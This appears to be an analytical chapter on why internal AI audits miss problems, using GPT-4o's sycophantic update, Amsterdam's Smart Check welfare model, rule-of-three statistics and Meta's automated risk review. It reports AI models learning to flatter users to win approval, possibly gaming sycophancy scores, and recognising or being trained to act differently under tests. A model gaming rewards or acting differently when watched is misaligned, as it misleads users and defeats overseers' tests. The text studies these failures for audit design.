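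OpenAI had four main kinds of check. Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed datasets covering areas such as maths, coding and personality. Safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm a malicious user might do. In A/B tests, a small number of real users tried the new model and the company tracked their reactions. Finally, in "vibe checks", experienced employees spent time talking to the model.

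The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem because they also used thumbs-up data, and a model that had learned to win approval would score well on them.

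OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. None of the company's pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. It was researching related issues, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post-mortem, software developer Willison (2025) considers the company's biggest mistake to be trusting the metrics over the testers' impressions.

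OpenAI's account may understate what the testers knew. The company wrote that the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. If that is right, the testers had identified the problem as sycophancy before the launch.

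A researcher had described the wider risk in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm from training chatbots to keep people engaged "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI's Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. But the company had no test of whether the model followed that principle, so when it had to weigh numbers against impressions, it had no number for sycophancy.

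After the failure, OpenAI admitted that its evals "won't catch everything." It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early, and explain the known limitations of even small updates.

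Withdrawing the update only partly fixed the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a March version that was also too sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. Those cases were not confined to the few days of the April update, and they don't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

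In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If it used the same scoring method for training and testing, the model may partly have learned what earns a good score, just as the April version had learned what pleases users.

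OpenAI has continued to add tests, creating more evaluation sets in October 2025 as part of work with over 170 mental health experts. By August 2026, its tests included long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which describes an update to ChatGPT's models.

However, a company may launch a model despite a bad test result. In the self-harm conversations, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Sol anyway, noting that online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable answers, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. This decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025, because the simulated users are deliberately difficult and the online experiments checked for harmful answers rather than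 customer satisfaction. But OpenAI again gave reassuring results from real users more weight than a warning from another test.

### Open questions and the right to halt

Defenders of internal audits can reply that a good audit involves more than comparing a system with a list. SMACTR's auditors interview engineers and ask "what if" questions. Raji and colleagues also suggest asking people to revisit their first assessment and consider whether they might come to regret it. Company X can stop the child-abuse tool because of ethical doubts alone. Mökander and Floridi similarly see the auditor's job as making sure that "the right questions have been asked".

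Giving testers the power to halt a launch helps most with problems that somebody senses but cannot measure. GPT-4o's testers sensed such a problem, and the update might never have reached the public if they had been able to stop it. The downside of this power depends on how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, which we can't learn from a single bad launch. If testers object to every other update, the company will probably stop listening to them.

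Open questions do less to settle disputes about values. An auditor who asks "fair in what sense?" about the screening tool will expose the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, and can make the team write down which it chose and why. Mökander and colleagues hope that audits will lead to compromises that are "at least publicly defensible", but someone still has to decide how many needless investigations in North are worth finding one more endangered child in South.

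When a problem is good for business, the right to halt a launch is useful only to the extent that the person who holds it is independent. OpenAI has promised to block launches on qualitative evidence, but OpenAI still makes the decision. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT announced a "Code Orange" because of competitive pressure and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A tester who wants to delay an update because it feels wrong has to argue against targets like that.

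Auditors also need to put open questions to people who can answer them. The team that objected to the April update had spent years shaping ChatGPT's tone, so they were well placed to notice when the chatbot became too eager to please. If a photo booth's auditors interviewed only people who smile readily for photographs, they might get no useful answer to "Who might the camera ignore?"

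## Which problems do employees fail to notice?

What people notice about a system depends partly on their experiences. When the photo booth doesn't respond to a customer, the customer will know within a minute, but its engineers may never find out. Standpoint theory, which began in feminist philosophy, holds more generally that people's position in society shapes what they know, so those affected by an institution often know things about it that the people running it don't.

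Applied to AI, the argument is that developers build in assumptions they don't notice, because nothing in their own lives contradicts them. Suppose a team building a tool to detect welfare fraud lets it consider the number of addresses in an applicant's file. A long list may look suspicious to someone who has rarely moved, but someone who has fled a violent partner or slept on friends' sofas can think of other explanations.

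The case for consulting disadvantaged people doesn't depend on the stronger claim, made in some versions of the argument, that they understand the whole system better than its makers do. A welfare applicant may be wrong about why a model flagged her and still know why she has had five addresses. Engineers can find unfairness by measurement, for example by comparing how often the model wrongly flags women and men. But somebody has to choose which groups to compare, and people tend to choose groups they have already thought of.

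An honest auditor who would be delighted to find a flaw can still miss it. This problem needs a different remedy from the pressure auditors face when they do notice a flaw. Making auditors independent of management gives them less reason to hide a flaw but doesn't help them see it. An outside consultant with a similar background may miss the same things.

Employees also rank ethical concerns differently from the public. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 survey that compared AI practitioners with a representative sample of Americans. The practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the public cared more about safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. So an audit team that cares about ethics can still spend its time on concerns that the public considers less urgent.

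### People who are neither customers nor users

Employees most easily overlook people who are affected by a product but don't use it. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and colleagues give the example of policing software. The company that makes it naturally puts its police customers first, although residents of the areas they patrol may want something different from it. The police can complain or cancel their contract if the software overlooks a burglary, but when it contributes to a needless stop, the person stopped has no contract with the company and may not know the software exists.

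Raji and colleagues argue that internal audits reinforce this, because companies base them on legal requirements and their own principles. At most, these audits tend to favour the concerns of regulators and customers, mainly to reduce the company's liability. Residents can go to the press or to court, but usually only after the software is in use.

Better customer feedback wouldn't reach people who are affected by a system but don't use it. Deng and colleagues list the outsiders whom companies most commonly involve in ethics work as users, experts in fields such as medicine, and the workers who label data, but not affected non-users. Companies can miss users' problems too. Raji and colleagues note that people who experience hate online often define hate speech very differently from regulators and companies, and that some moderation tools have censored the people they were meant to protect.

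### Unequal results behind a good average

Auditors who think to check how a system treats a particular group may still lack the data to do it. Suppose they test a face-recognition system on 900 people with light skin and 100 with dark skin. It misidentifies 9 of the first group (1%) and 20 of the second (20%). The overall error rate is 2.9%, and auditors can't tell from it that the rate is twenty times higher for people with dark skin. To find that out, they need to know which test subjects have dark skin.

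The US National Institute of Standards and Technology regularly tests commercial face-recognition software, but for years it did not measure demographic differences. According to Raji and colleagues, it therefore missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The institute is a government agency with no product to sell, so a conflict of interest is unlikely to explain the omission.

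Companies often lack demographic data because the law restricts its collection, or because a customer holds it. Engineers can also make the problem worse while trying to be fair. Deng and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which practitioners tried to reduce bias by removing sex from a model's data. But a model can often infer sex from other facts, such as part-time work, and a team that deletes the information altogether can't check whether it does.

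*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes a partial way around the gap, using software that searches for clusters of people with unusually bad results without data on anyone's demographic group. The paper tests it on an algorithm that the Dutch student-finance agency used from 2012 to 2023 and that contributed to indirect discrimination. The software can help auditors decide where to look, but they still have to find out who is in a cluster and whether the difference is unfair.

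### What 161 studies of practitioners found

Deng and colleagues found 161 peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry, and read them all without using generative AI. Most of the studies (106) used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two included controlled experiments. The review therefore shows mostly what practitioners say about their work. Most of the studies concern predictive models, so the findings may not apply to companies that build chatbots. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft.

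Practice has improved since 2019. In the early studies, many developers had never considered fairness relevant to their work, and some discovered bias only "by happenstance". Since 2023, more developers have described established procedures for fairness testing, and some teams now consider possible bias while defining the problem. Companies also involve users more often, including in audits meant to find cases the internal team might overlook. But this contact usually goes through user experience researchers and tends to come after the team has settled the core features, so users can point out faults in a product but have little say in its purpose.

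More than 120 of the studies report that practitioners, even those responsible for ethics work, often lack the expertise to do it well. Some misread their tools and gain false confidence. In a 2020 study, data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and used them to explain away a model's suspicious behaviour. In a 2023 study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding what the metrics meant, then tried to justify the model with the ones they picked.

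More than 120 studies also mention that companies give ethics work less priority than other AI development. Teams are short of staff and have to fit their evaluations into the product team's schedule and budget. Practitioners in two recent studies said they could have analyzed bias more deeply with more time. These constraints are worse at start-ups than at large companies. Some apparent blind spots may therefore be problems that nobody had time to look for. However, the number of studies doesn't show how many companies give ethics work less priority, and researchers who ask about obstacles are likely to hear about them.

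Involving outsiders is hard even for teams that want to. Experts are expensive and have little free time, and in two studies, budget and scheduling problems stopped teams from bringing them in to evaluate models. Privacy rules make it hard for developers of medical AI to share data with clinicians. Managers hesitate to show unfinished features to outsiders. User complaints often arrive through customer support, which companies rarely design to pick up ethical concerns. Workers who label data may see that their instructions are biased but have few ways to tell the developers.

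Companies also struggle to recruit people from marginalised groups to test products, partly because of the same restrictions on demographic data. A company that doesn't know which of its users are disabled can't see whether a product works less well for them, and can't easily invite them to test it and point out problems.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam tried harder than most organisations to overcome these obstacles. In 2019, it began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Officials had reason to be careful because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The government resigned in 2021 over the resulting scandal, in which nearly 35,000 parents faced false accusations. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper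 Trouw and published the findings in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

Officials investigating an applicant may request bank records or visit the home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped Smart Check would flag fewer people than caseworkers did while finding a larger share of the applications with serious errors. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

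The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose scores are relatively easy to explain. The city's public Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, mentions assessments of privacy and human rights risks, staff training in using the model's output, and checks by several employees before any decision on benefits. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

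City staff first presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. The council's feedback led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued", and it stopped taking part.

The council called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Among 1,000 applications, that would be 30 frauds and 970 honest applicants. A model that wrongly flagged 5% of the honest applicants would flag about 49 of them, more than the 30 frauds. The city could answer that it was also looking for honest mistakes that might later put people in debt, which are probably more common than fraud.

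The first bias test came in May 2022. The city had decided that a fair model would wrongly flag the same share of each group, so that needless investigations would fall evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model by several measures:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
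| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one, although a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly. The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same kind of test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

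The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. The nationality gap almost disappeared, but they did not try to correct the gap between men and women. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women.

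In mid-2023, the city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than the old process did and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The threshold for flagging was probably too low, since more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. That would explain the extra flags, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversed bias harder to explain.

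City staff discovered these biases themselves, which counts in favour of internal testing, but they missed another. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. Full-time parents had already fared worse than non-parents before the reweighting, and the gap grew afterwards. A spokesperson acknowledged that the city's bias analysis "did not look at whether a benefit applicant had children or not".

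The city had the data it needed to run this test, but apparently nobody on the team thought to do so. When the journalists asked, the city ran their tests on its own records and sent back results for full-time and part-time parents. Parents weren't an obscure group either, since an older scoring system that Amsterdam had used counted parenthood as a risk factor. The city's figures need some caution, because it couldn't exactly reproduce its own earlier results when it ran the journalists' tests.

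After the pilot, the project's manager, Paul de Koning, said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve it, but in late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased too.

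The pilot's failure is only weak evidence that the Participation Council saw something the employees missed, because the council opposed the whole idea and would have looked right whenever it failed. The council's view of the old process is better evidence. The city needed a bias test to learn that caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men. Anke van der Vliet, a council member who had helped found a group called Women on Welfare in the late 1970s, told the journalists that she and her colleagues had "always said" the existing system was discriminatory.

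### What carries over to companies

Parts of this story depended on Amsterdam being a public body. Dutch law requires cities to involve welfare recipients in decisions about welfare. Journalists obtained the model through a public records request, and elected politicians could question the official in charge. A company usually faces none of this, so if one had made the same mistake about parents, the public might never have found out. The city also had demographic data that many companies lack, and it lost no customers when it stopped.

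A company could easily miss a group the way the Amsterdam team missed parents. The team tested the groups it had thought of, corrected the gap that worried it most, and took the improved result as a reason to continue. A company that sells hiring software could test it carefully for gender and ethnic bias and never check how it treats people who took years off work to care for a relative. Amsterdam is a single case, so we can't infer from it how often this happens, but its safeguards were unusually thorough.

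### Who chooses the panel and interprets its answers

A company could set up a panel of affected people or invite users to run their own audits. The Participation Council influenced the choice of variables, which shows that a panel can improve a system. But Raji and colleagues point out that even when an assessment includes outsiders, the organisation's staff typically arrange the consultation and interpret the answers.

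Amsterdam's staff accepted the council's advice where it was compatible with going ahead and overrode its advice to stop. De Koning told the journalists that there was "too much emotion in that group". In Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence*, a guide to involving residents in AI projects, the city credits the council with "valuable input" and mentions that the algorithm was eventually discontinued, but leaves out that the council had asked for this. The city's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, still described the model as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and gave no results from the pilot.

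The organisation can also choose who sits on the panel. In January 2024, the city abolished the Participation Council. The city's official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), attributes this to an evaluation that found the arrangement wasn't working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. A year later, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor. The city's executive appoints the members, using a profile it writes. Former members of the old council can't join, because the city wants to give other people a turn. That aim is reasonable, but the rule excludes the people with the most experience of questioning Smart Check. However, the new council may give advice without being asked, and the executive must explicitly consider any advice that arrives on time. A company's panel would have these rights only if the company granted them.

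Letting a panel make the final decision would create other problems. Fifteen people cannot represent Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, and those who volunteer may have stronger views than the rest. Somebody also has to consider applicants who would benefit from a better system, such as those caseworkers now investigate for no good reason.

Audits led by users give the company less control over the questions, since users can try whatever occurs to them. But the company still decides which user reports to take seriously, and people who are affected by the system but don't use it don't take part. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners are often unsure how to run such audits, who has to approve them and what safeguards they need. They also warn that a company that pays for an outside evaluation controls its terms.

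A more modest reform would be to let a panel choose some of the tests and publish its advice in its own words, alongside the company's reply. The company would still make the decision, but it would no longer choose all the tests or be the only one to describe the results. In Amsterdam, a test for parents would have taken little work, because the city already had the data. We can't know whether the Participation Council would have asked for one, since it withdrew two months before the first bias test.

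## What can tests before release not show?

Amsterdam's staff missed the bias against parents because they never tested for it. But a team can test for the right problem and still not find it. A photo booth that fails to detect one smile in a thousand has about a 90% chance of handling a hundred test pictures without a failure.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing each time someone uses it, and auditors run n independent tests. The chance that all the tests come out clean is (1 − p)^n. The auditors don't know p, but they can work out how high it could be before a clean result would be surprising, which by convention means less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows:

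p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.1%. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, that allows up to 100,000 daily failures. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the auditors would need about 300 million clean tests. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the formula for other confidence levels. At 99%, the bound rises to about 4.6/n, so the auditors would need even more tests.

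Drug researchers call the 3/n bound the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that never occurred in a trial, although it can make them look more common than they are. The bound is the highest rate that fits the evidence, so a chatbot with no failures in 3,000 tests may have a failure rate far below 0.1%.

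The bound also assumes that auditors recognise every failure that occurs in their tests. When a medical trial finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. If the software that grades a chatbot's answers spots only half of the failures, the bound after 3,000 tests with no detected failures is 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

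### Small groups

The rule of three also applies to subgroups, where the bound is much looser. Suppose the photo booth's auditors sort customers by six attributes, such as age, skin tone and style of smiling, and each attribute has three values, which makes 3^6 = 729 groups. If the auditors spread 10,000 test pictures evenly, each group gets about 14, and 14 tests without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to about 19%. If the camera fails one time in ten for some group, it would still pass all 14 of that group's tests 23% of the time.

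The auditors would also get false leads. If the true failure rate were 1% in every group, about six of the 729 groups would show two or more failures by chance and seem to have a serious problem. To lower the bound to 1% for every group, the auditors would need about 300 tests without a failure in each, or almost 220,000 in total.

They could examine one attribute at a time instead. Each of the three age bands would then have more than 3,000 pictures, enough for a bound of about 0.1%. But this can miss a failure that affects only a combination of attributes, such as older people with dark skin who smile with their mouths closed.

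### One answer per question

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, but safety tests often sample only one or a few answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests, including one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. For each request, they first took a single answer, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers.

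| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and with this many answers, even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would end up in the last column even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge is more accurate than that, but its mistakes may still account for part of the increase.

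Running each prompt a few more times doesn't help much. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7% of model-prompt pairs produced no failures in three tries. With no failures in three tries, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 63%.

Internal auditors with access to a model's inner workings can estimate rare failure rates with fewer tries. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration to estimate the original model's failure rate. For example, if the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500 tries, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the original's failure rate is about 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would take thousands of tries to find a failure that rare.

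Auditors can also extrapolate from their test results. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer. They then looked at how quickly the highest of these probabilities rose as they added questions, and projected the trend to larger numbers of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts are imprecise, but a company can use them to anticipate failures that have not yet occurred in its tests.

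### When tests do not resemble real use

These calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of what people will do with the system. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's real conversations are of a kind that no test includes, and the chatbot fails in 10% of those. The chatbot could pass all 3,000 tests, but its overall failure rate would be 0.2%, twice the calculated bound. Running more tests of the same kind would lower the bound but leave the failure rate unchanged.

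Angell and colleagues found that even ordinary rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should specify the version, setting and users to which a finding applies. If any of these changes, the finding should not automatically carry over.

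### Harms that develop after release

Some failures take time to appear. If a chatbot has a 0.1% chance of encouraging a user's delusion in each reply, a test of one reply will almost never show it, but a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of including at least one such reply. The real risk may be higher, because each reply builds on the earlier ones and a chatbot that has gone along with a delusion once may keep doing so. Auditors can simulate long conversations, as OpenAI now does, but not the effect of months of daily use on a person.

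Feedback loops start only when people act on a system's output. Imagine two neighbourhoods with the same amount of drug dealing. Policing software sends three times as many patrols to the first because police made more arrests there in the past, and the extra patrols lead to about three times as many arrests. When the company retrains the software, the new arrests seem to confirm that the first neighbourhood is worse. Auditors who checked the software's predictions against past arrests before release would probably have approved it, because those records were already distorted. Raji and colleagues hope that internal audits can anticipate such loops. An auditor might well anticipate this one by asking how police decide where to patrol, but the test scores would be little help.

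The system also changes after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" as a company adjusts the model or the software around it, or as users change their behaviour. For example, the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users went into a product already in wide use.

Even a system that never changes accumulates risk. Raji and colleagues point out that aviation allows critical systems at most one failure in a billion hours of use, and that the Boeing 737 MAX accidents happened anyway. A system with a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident each day has a 31% chance of at least one in ten years. Raji and colleagues cite the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a theorem which implies that an accident eventually becomes certain if the daily risks are independent and their sum grows without limit. A company can avoid this only by continuing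 to reduce the risk after release.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a clean result may reveal little about how it behaves with real users. Many tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), models mentioned that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether they behave as intended, in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from such tests, but in only 0.018% of real traffic. Tests that simulated real use came much closer to the rate in real traffic, so more realistic tests can reduce the problem.

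The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a developer's model mentions being tested when it is in a safety evaluation and when it is in real use. It cautions that a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic reported that the internal activity of its model Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when their output states that they are being tested. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was testing appeared to recognise the evaluation.

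Internal auditors may have an advantage here too. The same paper describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently in tests. They then adjusted its internal activity, which made it behave during a test as it did with real users. Few outsiders have the access to do this with a company's unreleased model.

### Audits by the company's own AI

AI can do some of the auditing, which makes it more practical to run large numbers of tests. An AI auditor could generate and grade thousands of long conversations overnight, or read every product proposal in a company.

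Meta has automated much of its product risk review. Until 2025, employees checked new features of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks such as privacy violations and harm to minors, and had to approve them before they reached billions of users. According to internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025), the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" that listed risks and requirements. The team would then verify for itself that it had met them. Employees would review a project if it involved new risks or if the product team wanted their feedback.

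Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, but the documents showed it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's description. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, according to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He described software that applies rules people have written in advance, such as rules for deleting data, and sends employees the issues it flags and anything the rules don't cover.

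If Sherman is right, the quality of the review depends heavily on the rules and the questionnaire. A product team that doesn't notice a new risk may give answers that make its project look routine. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

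In October 2025, Meta laid off more than 100 employees from its risk team, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which cites the New York Times. Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer for products, told staff that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and by March 2026 AI was doing a first pass in most cases, according to Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026). The software looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Employees check its work and concentrate on novel or high-impact cases.

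Catching problems that early is an advantage, but Protti gives no figures for how many problems the new process catches or misses, so outsiders can't compare it with the old one. Meta told NPR that it audits the automated decisions, but an audit that finds no mistakes can still leave many undetected. If 18,000 projects a year went ahead without human review and auditors found no mistakes in a random sample of 300, then by the rule of three, up to about 180 of the decisions could still be wrong.

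An AI auditor is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the system it audits. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, and an AI auditor usually misses one harmful answer in ten. If the auditor's misses are unrelated to the chatbot's errors, only 0.1% of the chatbot's answers are harmful and undetected. But if both models learned the same falsehood from similar training data, the auditor may approve nearly all the harmful answers.

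Models from different companies can share errors too. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on medical questions. All 34 got the worst question wrong, and 33 made an error the study classed as high-risk. Groups of strong models that agreed with each other tended to get the same questions wrong as individual models did, so a second opinion from another model could have been falsely reassuring.

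An AI auditor may also do worse work than the employee it replaces. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. These tasks weren't ethics audits, but the result is a reason not to let a model review a product alone.

Human auditors also share blind spots with their colleagues, so a fair comparison would test both human and AI auditors. A company could plant known faults in products and count how many its employees and its AI auditor each find. This would not show how well either finds faults that nobody thought to plant.

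### Working to a launch date

Most of these limits apply to every auditor. An outsider who runs 3,000 tests without finding a failure gets the same 0.1% bound as an employee and can't test next month's update either. Outsiders who test before release may also be short of time. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers demand very quick results from them. But an outsider who examines a product after release can study how people use it without delaying a launch.

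A launch date limits how many tests an internal team can run and how long each can last. The slowest tests, such as those for long conversations and small groups, are the easiest to cut. The product team also has a reason to resist delays. Meta, for example, evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch, according to NPR.

A team facing a deadline may also reuse its tests. If a model fails 5 of 3,000 tests, engineers may retrain it on those five and run the same 3,000 again. The second run may show no failures, but the 3/n bound no longer applies because the model has been trained on some of the tests. To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, the engineers would need the model to pass 3,000 new tests.

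### Monitoring after release

The main remedy for these limits is to keep checking a system once people are using it. Makers of medical devices already do this, and call it post-market surveillance. A chatbot fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has only a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 tests. If the company first releases the chatbot to 1% of its users, and those users have a million conversations a day, the fault will occur about ten times on the first day. These are also real conversations, so the auditors don't have to guess what users will do.

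Brundage and colleagues want continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes quickly, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and periodic in-depth assessments of things that change more slowly, such as safety culture. They also propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding expire when a key assumption no longer holds. Internal auditors are well placed to do much of this work because the company usually has records of how people use its product.

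Finding ten bad conversations in a million is still difficult. If monitoring software wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, employees will get about 1,000 false alarms a day along with the ten real cases. Reading the flagged conversations may also intrude on users' privacy. Complaints can help, but many people don't complain, and some don't know they have a reason to. A job applicant unfairly rejected by hiring software may see only a polite email. Drug regulators face a similar problem and advise against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

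Monitoring also detects most harm only after it has happened, which may be acceptable for a photo booth but is much less so for a tool that screens reports of child abuse. Jones and colleagues note that for some risks a single failure can be catastrophic, so a company can't rely on monitoring to discover them. For less severe harms, the company can decide before launch how many failures would make it withdraw the product, since that decision will be harder to make impartially once the product has customers.

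## Are findings reported, and does the company act on them?

Suppose the photo booth's auditors do test it on people with unusual smiles, and the camera ignores one in five of them. Company X could still release the booth unchanged. The auditor might sincerely believe that this failure rate is acceptable for a photo booth. Or she might call the failure serious, and her boss might change "serious" to "minor" before the report goes out. Or the head of the product might read the full report and launch anyway. These problems need different remedies. For example, protecting auditors from retaliation won't help if they sincerely believe that the booth is fine.

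### Auditors who believe what suits their employer

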